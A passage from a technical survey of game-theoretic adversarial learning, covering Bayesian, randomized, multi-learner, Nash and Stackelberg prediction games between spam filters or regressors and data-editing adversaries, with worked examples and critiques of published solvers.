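$$\dot{x}_i = x_i - \frac{c_{G,i}\,(w^\top x_i - z_i)}{1 + c_{G,i}\lVert w\rVert^2}\; w .$$

The edit divides the gap between the prediction and the target by $1 + c_{G,i}\lVert w\rVert^2$. A data generator with a very large cost factor $c_{G,i}$ moves the prediction almost exactly to the target, and one with a factor of zero changes nothing.

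A learner that used the average cost factor could do badly. Suppose the sample is one instance with $x = 1$, $y = 1$ and $z = 0$, and the learner's cost is $(w\dot{x} - 1)^2 + 0.1\,w^2$. The data generator's cost factor is either 0 or 4, with equal probability. If the learner assumes the average factor of 2, its Nash weight is 1.42, because it expects the data generator to cut the feature to about 0.20 and compensates. Its weight in the Bayesian equilibrium is 0.97, because half the time the data generator leaves the feature alone, and a learner with a weight of 1.42 would then predict 1.42 instead of 1. Against the data generator's Bayesian equilibrium strategy, the learner's average cost is 0.41 with a weight of 0.97 and 0.54 with a weight of 1.42.

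The prior relaxes only part of the assumption of full knowledge, because the data generator still has to anticipate $w^*$, which depends on the prior. Spammers would therefore have to know what a mail provider believes about their costs.

### Uniqueness when costs are uncertain

Großhans and colleagues gave conditions for a unique Bayesian equilibrium that apply only to squared losses. Guo and colleagues extended the result to other smooth convex costs, such as those with logistic loss. They wrote the game as a variational inequality, like the one used by the extragradient solver. Because the data generator's strategy is now a function of its cost factors, the inequality can have infinitely many unknowns. The equilibrium is unique if the pseudo-gradient is strictly monotone on average over the prior and the action sets are compact. If the pseudo-gradient is strongly monotone, the sets do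 not have to be compact.

This condition is Rosen's criterion averaged over the prior, and whoever applies the theorem has to check it. One of the paper's examples, with squared losses and no limits on either player, does not satisfy it. For a single instance with $y = 1$, $z = 0$ and all cost factors equal to 1, the pseudo-Jacobian is not positive definite at $w = \dot{x} = 2$.

For losses that curve alike, the 2012 uniqueness proof can be adapted to give a condition that is easier to check. Suppose the prior contains finitely many lists of positive cost factors. Replace each message by one copy per list, and let the learner weight each copy by the probability of its list. The result is a game between the learner and one player per copy. With squared-length regularizers as in the spam game, the earlier calculation then guarantees a unique equilibrium if

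$$\rho_L\,\rho_G > n\,\tau^2\; c_L^\top\, \mathbb{E}[c_G] .$$

Only the average cost factors appear in this bound, so a learner that is less certain about them does not need to regularize more. Uncertainty about $\rho_G$ does call for more regularization, because the bound then involves the average of $1/\rho_G$. Suppose a provider uses logistic losses and equal cost factors, and thinks that $\rho_G$ is equally likely to be 1 or 16. It needs $\rho_L$ to be at least 0.53, the average of 1 and 1/16. If it used the average value of $\rho_G$, 8.5, it would wrongly conclude that 0.12 was enough. Most of the 0.53 comes from the possibility that $\rho_G$ is 1, the case in which the adversary is penalized least for altering the data.

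The solver from 2013 had no proof of convergence. Guo and colleagues proposed two solvers with convergence proofs, one of them for priors with finitely many lists. At each step, this solver draws one list from the prior and updates only the weights and that list's transformed sample. With ten lists and 400 messages of 400 coordinates each, the game has 1,600,400 unknowns, but each step changes only 160,400 of them. If the game is strongly monotone, the average squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps.

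They tested a third method, rather than either solver, on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, and treated the spam label as a number to predict. They trained on 500 emails and tested on 500 others, which the data generator had edited according to its own equilibrium and to cost factors drawn from the prior. Over ten random splits, the third method had a lower prediction error than the 2013 solver, ordinary regularized regression and a Nash learner that used the prior's average. Regression and the Nash learner had fairly low errors only when the prior was narrow.

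However, the third method computes a Stackelberg leader's strategy rather than a Bayesian equilibrium, because it inserts the data generator's best response into the learner's cost and then minimizes over $w$. In the one-instance example above, it gives a weight of 0.76 instead of 0.97. The experiment therefore does not show how much a learner gains by playing the Bayesian equilibrium.

### Players who randomize

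*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* keeps the costs known but lets each player choose a probability distribution from a fixed family. In the support vector machine version, the learner chooses a mean and a variance for each weight, and the data generator does the same for each feature of each instance. The actual weights and data are then drawn from normal distributions with these parameters. Each player minimizes its expected cost. In equilibrium, neither player can lower its expected cost by changing its own means and variances, although a distribution outside the family might do so.

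The paper proves that an equilibrium exists if the expected costs are continuous, the sets of allowed parameters are convex and compact, and each player's expected cost is quasi-convex in its own parameters. A function is quasi-convex if it never rises and then falls along a straight line. This condition is weaker than convexity. It allows a realistic loss for the spammer that rises with the score and then levels off, which convexity ruled out earlier. But a sum of quasi-convex functions may not be quasi-convex, so adding the penalty for edits can make the condition fail. The spammer's total cost might then have one low point where the message is unchanged and another where it has changed enough to get through.

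For uniqueness, the paper uses Rosen's criterion and derives the condition

$$(\rho_L\lambda_L + m_L)\,(\rho_G\lambda_G + m_G) > M .$$

Here $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_G$ are the smallest curvatures of the players' expected regularizers, and $m_L$ and $m_G$ are those of their expected losses. $M$ measures how strongly one player's choice can affect the other's gradient. Unlike the 2012 theorem, this condition does not require the two losses to curve alike. It also covers the hinge loss, because averaging over normally distributed noise smooths the kink.

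In exchange, the players may need much more regularization. Consider an example with one spam message that has a single feature between 0 and 1, where the learner's weight lies between −1 and 1. With squared-length regularizers and the smallest amount of noise that the paper's experiments allow, the product $\rho_L\rho_G$ has to be above about 43, compared with 1 for the Nash support vector machine. With so little noise, the smoothed hinge still bends sharply, so a small move by one player can greatly change the other's gradient.

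The paper's support vector machine doesn't satisfy the condition anyway, because its threshold is unpenalized. Adding a small penalty on the threshold, or removing the threshold, would fix this for suitable values of the regularization parameters. The paper objects that a larger $\rho_L$ restricts the learner, while a larger $\rho_G$ restricts the simulated data generator and so gives the learner less reason to draw its boundary closely around the legitimate class.

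Neither player in this game benefits from randomizing. Noise raises the average of a convex loss, and the regularizers penalize variance directly, so each player does best with the smallest variance allowed. In the experiments, this minimum was 0.001 for each feature and 0.000001 for each weight. The equilibrium is random only because the game requires some variance. In the earlier games with zero-one loss, the players randomized because no pair of non-random actions was stable.

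### What randomizing gained against evasion

The paper tested its classifier against an evader that knows the weights and moves every malicious instance a fixed distance in the direction opposite to them. It measured the share of attacks each classifier detected when 1 percent of legitimate instances were wrongly blocked. This measure is more useful to a mail provider than the F-measure because it fixes the share of legitimate messages lost.

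One experiment used images of handwritten digits, with one digit treated as spam. Without an attack, all the classifiers detected almost every malicious image. Under attack, the randomized classifier was about as robust as the Nash support vector machine at telling 1 from 3. At telling 6 from 7, it was about as robust as the worst-case Invar-SVM, which did better than the Nash support vector machine. Other experiments used spam and malicious PDF files, and the paper reports that its approach improves the trade-off between detection and false alarms.

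The evader in these tests knows the weights, so the gain cannot come from hiding the classifier, which is the usual argument for randomizing. The classifier also differs from the Nash support vector machine in having an ordinary hinge loss, a threshold, and a data generator whose objective is to have every instance misclassified, including legitimate ones. Any of these differences could explain the results.

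The test was meant to show how the classifiers cope with attacks they were not designed for. But every classifier's parameters were chosen for their average performance on separate instances against the same kind of attack as in the test. The results may therefore overstate how well the classifiers would handle an evader that behaves differently.

### Several learners and one data generator

Spammers and malware authors usually send the same material to many organizations. Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, therefore model $N$ learners, each with its own weights $w_j$, and a data generator that makes one set of edits for all of them. Its cost is

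$$\theta_G = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_j^\top\dot{x}_i - z_i)^2 + \rho_G\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\dot{x}_i - x_i\rVert^2 .$$

Each learner has a squared loss on data of which a fraction $\beta$ is edited. The learners choose their weights at the same time, and the data generator responds after seeing them. The learners therefore play a Nash game with one another and jointly lead a Stackelberg game with the data generator. Tong and colleagues assume that everyone knows $\beta$ and $\rho_G$, but they relax this assumption in their experiments.

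The data generator makes larger edits when there are more learners, because its penalty for an edit is the same however many learners the edit deceives. Suppose one instance has $x = 1$, a correct value of 0 and a target of 10, with $\rho_G = 10$ and every learner's weight equal to 1. The data generator raises the feature to 1.82 with one learner, 2.5 with two and 5.5 with ten. $N$ learners with the same weights face the same edits as a single learner would if $\rho_G$ were divided by $N$. A learner that assumes it is the only target will therefore underestimate the edits. Each learner also ignores how its weights affect the data the others receive, an effect that a single merged learner would take into account.

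The data generator's best response again has an explicit formula. Tong and colleagues substitute it into the learners' costs, which leaves a simultaneous game among the learners alone. They show that this game has the same equilibria as the original. But each learner's cost now contains the inverse of a matrix that depends on everyone's weights, which makes the game hard to analyse. They replace it with an approximate game, based on an upper bound for each learner's loss on the edited data:

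$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_j^\top\dot{x}_i - y_i)^2 \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_j^\top\dot{x}_i^{(-j)} - y_i)^2 + \frac{\lVert z - y\rVert^2}{\rho_G^2}\,\lVert w_j\rVert^4 .$$

Here $\dot{x}_i^{(-j)}$ is the edit that the data generator would make if learner $j$ did not exist. The approximate game always has an equilibrium in which all learners use the same weights. According to the paper, this equilibrium is unique, and a learner can find it by solving a convex optimization problem.

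### How close the approximation is

The inequality does not always hold. In the example with two learners, the edited feature is 2.5, so each learner has a loss of 6.25. If the data generator targeted only the other learner, the feature would be 1.82 and the loss 3.31. The extra term adds 1, so the supposed upper bound is 4.31, which is below the true loss. The bound fails because the edit aimed at the other learner and the extra edit aimed at this one both raise the prediction, and squaring their combined effect gives more than the sum of the two squares. Doubling the right-hand side would make the inequality true.

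In other cases, the bound is far too high. For a single learner whose prediction would be correct without any edits, the bound is $(1+u)^2$ times the true loss, where $u = \lVert w\rVert^2/\rho_G$. This is 21 percent above the true loss for $u = 0.1$ and 121 times the true loss for $u = 10$. The true loss is limited because the data generator stops at its target, whereas the bound keeps growing with the weights. The approximation is therefore most accurate when edits are heavily penalized and the weights are small.

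Because the inequality fails, the approximate cost is not a guaranteed limit on what a learner can lose. The uniqueness result still holds, since it concerns the approximate game. The original game could still have several equilibria, and the equilibrium of the approximate game may not be one of them. But Tong and colleagues report that the resulting weights were much more robust to attacks than ordinary regularized regression. They also prove that the approximate equilibrium solves a robust optimization problem, in which a learner prepares for the worst case within set limits. This is a reason to use the weights regardless of how many equilibria the original game has.

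### What each game gives up for uniqueness

| Game | Requirement for uniqueness | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain costs, losses that curve alike | The 2012 bound, with average cost factors | The data generator must know the learner's prior |
| Randomized play | Enough regularization to outweigh every interaction between the players | Regularization may have to be very strong |
| Several learners | Replacing the learners' costs with approximate ones | The result does not cover the original game |

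Allowing for uncertainty about costs is the easiest of these changes to combine with a unique equilibrium, and it addresses the weakness that the spam experiments showed most clearly. A provider could list several plausible values of $\rho_G$, give each a probability, and check the bound before training, though it would still have to guess the probabilities.

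## The Stackelberg version: the data generator sees the classifier

A spammer who can send test messages to a mailbox can find out what the filter blocks before writing a campaign. The Nash prediction game excludes this, because neither player sees the other's move before choosing its own. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) keeps the two cost functions but changes the order of play. The learner commits to its weights $w$, and the data generator sees them before it alters the data.

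The learner can work out how the data generator will respond to any $w$, so it solves

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\dot{x}\,\in\, B(w)}\;\theta_L(w,\dot{x}), \qquad B(w) = \arg\min_{\dot{x}'}\;\theta_G(w,\dot{x}') .$$

$B(w)$ is the set of the data generator's best responses to $w$. If it contains several, the learner prepares for the one that is worst for it, because of the maximum.

In the earlier game of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, the adversary moves first. Brückner and Scheffer point out that a learner who moves second only has to train an ordinary classifier on the data it sees, and that an adversary has little reason to announce its plans.

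### Why such problems are hard

The learner's optimization problem contains the data generator's, which makes it a bilevel program. Jeroslow showed in 1985 that bilevel programs are NP-hard even when all objectives and constraints are linear.

Much of the difficulty comes from limits on what the data generator can do. For example, word counts cannot fall below zero. As the filter's weight on "prize" grows, the sender uses the word less, until the count reaches zero. At that weight, the sender's response has a kink, and so does the objective the learner minimizes. Each word count in each message is either at its limit or not, so every additional count doubles the number of possible combinations. General methods replace the data generator's problem with its optimality conditions and then relax these either-or choices. According to Brückner and Scheffer, such methods work only on small problems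 and may not reach even a local optimum.

### One equation per message

Brückner and Scheffer avoid the kinks by removing the limits. They assume that every point in feature space corresponds to some possible message, that the penalty for edits is squared distance, and that the data generator's loss is convex with a continuous slope. The data generator's best response then has the same form as in the simultaneous game. Each message moves along $w$:

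$$\dot{x}_i = x_i + \tau_i\, w, \qquad \tau_i = -\kappa_i\;\ell_G'\big(w^\top x_i + \tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2,\; y_i\big), \qquad \kappa_i = \frac{n\,c_{G,i}}{\rho_G} .$$

Here $\tau_i$ is a step length and has nothing to do with the $\tau$ of the uniqueness bound. The equation for $\tau_i$ has exactly one solution, because its left side rises with $\tau_i$ and its right side never does. The data generator therefore has only one best response, the maximum drops out, and the learner's problem becomes

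$$\min_{w,\,\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\,\ell_L\big(w^\top x_i + \tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2,\; y_i\big) + \frac{\rho_L}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

subject to the equation for each $\tau_i$. For 400 emails with 400 coordinates each, this leaves 800 unknowns instead of 160,400.

The assumption about feature space gives the data generator more freedom than a real sender has, as the relaxation in the simultaneous game did. Brückner therefore calls the reduced problem a relaxed criterion in his thesis.

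In other ways, this version needs weaker assumptions than the 2012 uniqueness theorem. The two players' losses don't have to have the same curvature, and the learner's loss doesn't have to be convex. A provider with data on how much spammers care about different scores could therefore fit the sender's loss to those data, as long as the fitted loss is convex.

### What the solver can miss

The reduced problem is still not convex, because the score contains the product $\tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2$ and the equations for the step lengths are not linear. In the earlier example, there is one legitimate message at $x = 0$ and both regularization parameters are 0.25. The sender also wants a low score, so it moves the feature to the opposite side of zero from $w$, and the learner's objective has the same value at $w$ and $-w$. That value is 0.693 at $w = 0$ and falls to 0.4245 at $w = 1.088$ and $w =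 -1.088$, but a convex function can't have a peak between two low points.

Brückner and Scheffer propose sequential quadratic programming, which repeatedly replaces the objective with a quadratic approximation and the constraints with linear ones, then solves the simpler problem. They prove that it can find a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which generalize the rule that the slope is zero at a minimum. The proof requires the learner's loss to have two continuous derivatives and the data generator's loss to have three. The logistic loss meets both requirements, but the trigonometric loss from the Nash support vector machine fails the second because its third derivative is discontinuous.

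A KKT point need not be a minimum. In the example, $w = 0$ is a KKT point although every nearby weight has a lower objective value, and a solver that starts there will stop immediately. Starting from several weights makes it less likely that the solver will return such a point, but does not rule it out. The researchers ran their experiments with Ipopt, an interior-point solver, so their result about sequential quadratic programming does not directly cover those runs.

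### Three kinds of data generator

Brückner and Scheffer work out the game for three losses of the data generator, two of which lead back to existing classifiers.

Under the worst-case loss, the data generator's loss is the negative of the learner's, and both players use the same cost factors. If the learner's loss is curved, the two losses cannot both be convex, so the reduction above does not apply. But the data generator's problem splits into one maximization per message, and Brückner and Scheffer replace the penalty for editing with a limit on how far each message can move. If the learner uses the hinge loss, this gives the support vector machine for invariances, which Teo and colleagues published in 2007 and which was the Invar-SVM baseline in the spam experiments.

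The penalty and the limit are equivalent only for one filter at a time, though the paper describes them as equivalent without this condition. With the hinge loss, a penalized data generator that edits a spam message moves it by $\kappa_i\lVert w\rVert$, so an equivalent limit would have to grow with $\lVert w\rVert$. The penalized response is also not always unique. If a spam message scores $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa_i\lVert w\rVert^2$, leaving it alone and moving it are equally good for the data generator, but only moving it causes the learner a loss.

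With a **linear loss**, the data generator's loss is the score itself, so its slope is 1 everywhere and every step length is $-\kappa_i$. Editing lowers each score by $\kappa_i\lVert w\rVert^2$. A learner with the hinge loss then has no loss on a spam message if its original score is at least $1 + \kappa_i\lVert w\rVert^2$, and none on a legitimate message if its original score is at most $-1 + \kappa_i\lVert w\rVert^2$. For equal cost factors, $\rho_G = 10$ and a weight vector of length 2, these thresholds are $1.4$ for spam and $-0.6$ for legitimate mail.

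Li and Shawe-Taylor introduced a support vector machine with uneven margins of this kind in 2003 to sort Chinese documents. In their method the user sets the margins directly, whereas in the game the penalty for editing and the size of the weights determine them. As $\rho_G$ grows, the margins even out and the filter becomes an ordinary support vector machine.

This sender edits a letter to a friend as heavily as an advertisement, which is hard to believe. This assumption also makes the learner's problem non-convex. The learner's loss on edited spam is convex in $w$, but on legitimate mail the term $-\kappa_i\lVert w\rVert^2$ gives the learner a reason to increase its weights in any direction, because the sender then lowers the scores further.

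**Logistic loss.** With $\ell_G(z) = \log(1 + e^{z})$, the equation for the step length becomes

$$\tau_i\,\big(1 + e^{-w^\top x_i - \tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2}\big) = -\kappa_i .$$

A message with a very high score moves almost as far as it would under the linear loss. One whose edited score is zero moves half that distance, and one with a very low score hardly moves. This variant meets the conditions for both the reduction and the solver's guarantee. In the 2011 spam tests, it won more comparisons than it lost against every other filter.

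### Why the learner gains from committing

The learner does not need a uniqueness theorem here, because the data generator sees $w$ and has only one best response to it. The learner can pick any of several equally good weights, such as 1.088 and −1.088 in the example. The data generator also needs less information, since it has to know only the weights and not the learner's cost function or training method.

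Committing is also never worse for the learner than a Nash equilibrium. Let $b_G(w)$ be the data generator's best response, $w^*$ the learner's Stackelberg weights and $(w', \dot{x}')$ any Nash equilibrium. Then

$$\theta_L\big(w^*, b_G(w^*)\big) \;\le\; \theta_L\big(w', b_G(w')\big) \;=\; \theta_L(w', \dot{x}') .$$

The inequality holds because the learner could have committed to $w'$. The equality holds because $\dot{x}'$ is the only best response to $w'$. Neither step depends on how many Nash equilibria exist or how strongly the players regularize.

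Committing first can help the learner a lot when some of the Nash equilibria are bad for it. In the earlier game with one spam message at $\sqrt{2}$, the learner's cost ranges from 0.025 to 0.36 across the Nash equilibria. If the learner commits first, it chooses a weight of about 4.8 and its cost is 0.022.

The proof requires the data generator's best response to be unique. A data generator might otherwise be indifferent between two edits, one harmless to the learner and one harmful. The harmless edit may be part of a Nash equilibrium, but a learner that prepares for the worst response must assume the harmful one.

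The proof also covers only the best possible $w^*$, which a solver may not find. If the regularization meets the 2012 bound, a provider can compute the Nash equilibrium reliably. Otherwise, it may not know which equilibrium to play. The Stackelberg solution is well defined either way but harder to compute. A provider that has found a Nash equilibrium could start the Stackelberg solver from the equilibrium's weights and accept only changes that lower the learner's objective. The result would be at least as good for the learner as that equilibrium.

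### One spam email again

The example with one spam email at $x = 1$, logistic losses and both regularization parameters at 1 shows how the learner's reasoning changes. Let $s_i$ be the score of message $i$ after editing. If the learner takes the edited message as given, its score changes with the weights at the rate $\dot{x}_i = x_i + \tau_i w$. If it allows for the data generator's response, the rate is

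$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial w} = \frac{x_i + 2\,\tau_i\, w}{1 + \kappa_i\,\ell_G''(s_i)\,\lVert w\rVert^2} .$$

The edit now counts twice because larger weights would also make the sender move the message further. The denominator appears because the sender's loss is steeper at a higher score, so the sender edits more when the score rises.

At the Nash weight of 0.346, the learner in the simultaneous game expects an extra unit of weight to add 0.803 to the score. Once the sender responds, the actual gain is 0.589. A learner that anticipates this response reduces its weight to 0.290.

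| Filter | Weight | Score after editing | Learner's cost, sender responds | Learner's cost, no editing | Sender's cost, sender responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.401 | 0.308 | 0.631 | 0.593 | 0.886 |
| Nash | 0.346 | 0.278 | 0.624 | 0.595 | 0.861 |
| Stackelberg | 0.290 | 0.243 | 0.621 | 0.601 | 0.835 |

Compared with the Nash filter, the Stackelberg filter lowers the learner's loss by 0.003 if the sender responds and raises it by 0.006 if the sender does nothing. The sender also gains, because a smaller filter weight gives it a lower score and less reason to edit.

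The reduction in the learner's total cost comes entirely from the regularizer. The Stackelberg filter has the lowest total cost but the highest logistic loss on the edited message, at 0.579, compared with 0.564 for the Nash filter and 0.551 for the ordinary filter. The regularizer is not a real expense, so a provider that cared only about this message would prefer the ordinary filter. Committing is certain to help only on the cost function that the learner minimizes, and a test on new mail could come out differently.

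### Exact solutions for squared losses

If both players have squared losses, a learner can find the global optimum. *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding, 2020) studies a sequential version of the earlier regression game with correct values $y_i$ and targets $z_i$. The data generator in this version is a self-interested data provider, such as a wine producer who wants a higher quality score, rather than an attacker.

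The penalty for each edit is $\rho_G\lVert\dot{x}_i - x_i\rVert^2$, and the learner has no regularizer. With $\alpha = \lVert w\rVert^2/\rho_G$, the prediction after the best edit is

$$\frac{w^\top x_i + \alpha\, z_i}{1 + \alpha} ,$$

which is a weighted average of the original prediction and the provider's target. Larger weights pull it closer to the target.

For a single instance with $x = 1$, $y = 1$, $z = 0$ and $\rho_G = 1$, the prediction is $w/(1+w^2)$. It is highest at $w = 1$, where it equals ½. At $w = 2$ it is only 0.4, because the provider edits more. The learner therefore does best by committing to a weight of 1, which gives an error of ¼. The simultaneous version of this game has no Nash equilibrium. For any edited feature $\dot{x}$ above zero, the learner would choose $w = 1/\dot{x}$, but the provider's response to $w$ is $\dot{x} = 1/(1+w^2)$. An equilibrium would therefore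 require $w = 1 + w^2$, which has no real solution.

The learner's total error is a ratio of polynomials in $w$ and is not convex. Bishop and colleagues find its minimum by bisection. They guess a value, check whether any weights achieve a lower error, and halve the range of possible values each time. Each check is a non-convex problem, but it involves only quadratic functions and the single constraint $\alpha = \lVert w\rVert^2/\rho_G$. The S-lemma therefore converts it into an equivalent semidefinite program, a convex problem that requires a certain matrix to be positive semidefinite.

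NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published a meta-review that called the results interesting but worried that the setting was "fairly narrow".

### Making the solution faster

In *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in tests that bisection had to solve about 30 semidefinite programs per data set. They showed that one is enough, because the value that bisection guesses can be a variable in the program. They then changed coordinates so that almost all of the matrix's off-diagonal entries become zero. The result is a second-order cone program, a simpler kind of convex problem, with one small constraint per feature and a few extra.

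On artificial data with 1,000 instances and 2,000 features, bisection took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program 178 seconds and the cone program 0.37 seconds. Wang and colleagues report that the cone program is more than 20,000 times faster than bisection, but they don't count the further 0.41 seconds for the matrix decomposition that prepares it. With that step included, the speed-up is about 9,700 times.

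They also compared prediction errors on 1,599 red wines, with a simulated producer who wanted higher scores. The three exact methods had lower average errors than ordinary regularized regression and the 2011 approach of Brückner and Scheffer. This suggests that missing the global optimum can make predictions worse in practice, although the simulated producer behaved exactly as the model assumed.

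The decomposition becomes slow when there are many features. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, removed it with a change of variables:

$$\tilde{w} = \frac{2\,w}{\sqrt{\rho_G}\,(1+\alpha)}, \qquad \tilde{\alpha} = \frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha + 1} .$$

These satisfy $\lVert\tilde{w}\rVert^2 + \tilde{\alpha}^2 = 1$, so every choice of weights becomes a point on a sphere. The prediction after editing becomes

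$$\frac{\sqrt{\rho_G}}{2}\,x_i^\top\tilde{w} + \frac{1 + \tilde{\alpha}}{2}\,z_i ,$$

which is linear in the new variables. The learner therefore has an ordinary least-squares problem, except that the solution must lie on the sphere.

Zero weights correspond to the point $\tilde{\alpha} = -1$, and infinitely large weights to $\tilde{\alpha} = 1$. The method assumes that some finite weights are optimal, which isn't always true. For example, if the provider's targets are the correct values, a learner whose model does not fit the data exactly can keep reducing its error by increasing its weights and letting the provider correct the predictions.

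Wang and colleagues show that, apart from logarithmic factors, the time needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum grows in proportion to $N/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $N$ is the number of non-zero entries in the data. This scaling suits text, since most words are absent from most messages. They tested two solvers. The first, a Krylov method, searches a growing sequence of small subspaces and only needs to multiply the data matrix by vectors. It was 11 to 61 times as fast as the cone program on dense artificial data with up to 10,000 features. The second, a Newton-type method on the sphere, was slower and is not guaranteed to reach the global optimum.

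*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest solver. It keeps two copies of the solution, one unconstrained and one on the sphere, and repeatedly pulls them together. Each step solves a linear system with the same matrix, so the solver factorizes it once and reuses the result. On very sparse data with 30,000 features, the solver was about twice as fast as the Krylov method for 15,000 instances but took about three times as long for 90,000.

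The published times leave some doubt about the faster result. Both papers timed the Krylov method on artificial data of the same size and sparsity, with 15,000 instances, 30,000 features and one entry in 10,000 non-zero:

| Solver | Time in the 2022 paper | Time in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Cone program | 991 s | 342 s |
| Krylov method | 0.037 s | 1.347 s |
| New solver | | 0.684 s |

The cone program ran almost three times as fast on the newer computer, but the Krylov method took 36 times as long. A difference in software may be the cause. With its 2022 timing, the Krylov method would be much faster than the new solver.

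Wei and colleagues also claim that their solver always converges to a global optimum, arguing that every KKT point of the problem is one. The one-instance game above is a counterexample. On its circle, both $\tilde{w} = 1$ and $\tilde{w} = -1$ satisfy the KKT conditions. The first gives the optimal weight of 1, with an error of ¼, but the second gives a weight of −1, with an error of 2.25, the highest possible. The 2022 paper gives the extra condition that identifies a global optimum, which a user can check once the solver stops. On the real data sets that Wei and colleagues report, the solver's results matched those of the cone program to within 0.01 percent.

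These methods are fast enough for large data sets, but they solve a different problem from the spam game. A squared loss penalizes a filter for giving obvious spam too high a score. The learner also has no regularizer, and adding the usual one would break the reformulation, because on the sphere $\lVert w\rVert^2$ becomes $\rho_G(1+\tilde{\alpha})/(1-\tilde{\alpha})$, which is not quadratic. For the logistic losses of the 2011 paper, a provider still has to rely on a solver that may not find the best filter.

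## Whether real evaders play Nash or Stackelberg

The case for each game comes largely from the same researchers, and each of their two papers gives a reason to doubt the other. Brückner and Scheffer presented the Stackelberg version at a conference in August 2011, and that month they and Kanzow submitted their paper on the simultaneous game to a journal.

The argument for the simultaneous game is that filters are secret. Brückner and colleagues point out that email providers and credit card companies do not publish full documentation of their security measures. They therefore think it is usually too pessimistic to assume that the data generator knows the whole filter.

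The argument for the Stackelberg game is that spammers can learn about a filter anyway by experimenting with it. Brückner and Scheffer warn that if the sender knows the filter, acts irrationally or follows a different equilibrium, the learner has no guarantee and playing Nash may be a bad choice.

### When the sender sees a Nash filter

Secrecy matters less than this warning suggests. Suppose the learner uses its Nash weights and the sender discovers them. With convex losses and squared distance as the penalty, the sender has only one best response to those weights, which is the edit it would have made in equilibrium. The learner's cost therefore stays the same. In the example with one spam email, it is 0.624 whether or not a rational sender sees the filter, and committing to a better weight would have lowered it only to 0.621. If there are several equilibria, discovery also keeps the two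 players from choosing different ones, since the sender can respond to the equilibrium filter it sees.

The opposite mistake does just as little harm in this example. If the learner uses the Stackelberg weight of 0.290 but the sender cannot see it and makes the Nash edit, the learner's cost is 0.626 instead of 0.624.

An irrational sender is a bigger problem, and it affects both games because both learners rely on the sender to minimize a known cost function. The sender's task is easier in the Stackelberg game, though, because responding to a visible filter is easier than working out an equilibrium.

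### Both games require the sender's costs

Whether or not the sender sees the filter, the learner needs $\rho_G$ to predict the edits, and in the spam experiments it could not infer $\rho_G$ from old mail. A wrong guess about $\rho_G$ can do more damage than a wrong guess about who moves first. Suppose that in the one-email example the sender sees the filter and edits carry only a small penalty, with the true $\rho_G$ equal to 0.25 and the learner's parameter $\rho_L$ still equal to 1.

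| What the learner assumes | Weight | Learner's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sender sees the filter, $\rho_G = 0.25$ (both correct) | 0.16 | 0.654 |
| Simultaneous moves, $\rho_G = 0.25$ | 0.24 | 0.664 |
| Sender sees the filter, $\rho_G = 1$ | 0.29 | 0.681 |
| Simultaneous moves, $\rho_G = 1$ | 0.35 | 0.707 |

Getting the order of moves wrong raises the learner's cost by about 0.009, and overestimating $\rho_G$ by a factor of four raises it by about 0.026. A learner that makes both mistakes would do better with a weight of zero, which gives a cost of 0.693.

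### Senders who know part of the filter

A spammer who sends test messages learns whether they arrive, which is much less than knowing every weight. The Nash and Stackelberg games are two ends of a range, and a provider can plan for something in between.

One simple way is to suppose that a share $q$ of senders sees the filter and the rest have to anticipate it. The learner then averages the two rates at which an extra unit of weight changes the score of an edited message. In the one-email example, its weight solves

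$$\rho_L\, w = \big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\Big[\,q\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial w} + (1-q)\,\dot{x}\,\Big],$$

where $s$ is the score after editing and $\partial s/\partial w$ takes the sender's response into account. With $q = 0$ this gives the Nash weight of 0.346, and with $q = 1$ the Stackelberg weight of 0.290. If half the senders see the filter, the weight is 0.316. A provider that is unsure how much spammers know therefore does not have to choose one game outright, although it would have to estimate $q$ as well as $\rho_G$.

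### When the data generator moves first

In a third group of games, which includes those of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues and of Liu and Chawla (2009), the data generator leads and the learner follows. Such games can describe real spam even if, as Brückner and Scheffer object, adversaries have little reason to announce their plans, because spammers can reveal a change without announcing it. If a campaign runs for a week and the provider retrains its filter every few hours, the filter soon adapts to the campaign. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues use much the same example in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) to argue that the order of play depends on how often each side adapts. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the best response to it, so the provider leads. If the provider adapts much faster than the spammers, a spammer who thinks ahead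 chooses messages with the retrained filter in mind, so the spammers lead.

Their paper proves versions of this claim for players who learn from experience. Over many rounds, each player's average loss only has to approach that of the best fixed choice, so the players don't have to calculate best responses. This describes spammers more plausibly than full rationality does, since a spammer could meet the condition by trying things and keeping what works.

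### Who gains from leading

Zrnic and colleagues also found that both sides can prefer the data generator to lead. Their clearest example is a regression problem in which people want a high predicted outcome. The features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, and the true weights $\beta$ have length 1. Each person can shift their features by a distance of up to 3.

If people shift by a distance $m$ in the direction of $\beta$, the learner's best response is $w = \beta/(1+m^2)$. The shift then raises their predictions by $m/(1+m^2)$, which is highest at $m = 1$. People who lead therefore shift by 1, and their predictions rise by 0.5. A larger shift would shrink the learner's weights enough to reduce this gain. People who follow take the weights as given, so they always shift by the full 3. The learner therefore uses $\beta/10$, and their predictions rise by only 0.3. The learner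 is also worse off when it leads, with an extra loss of 0.45 instead of 0.25.

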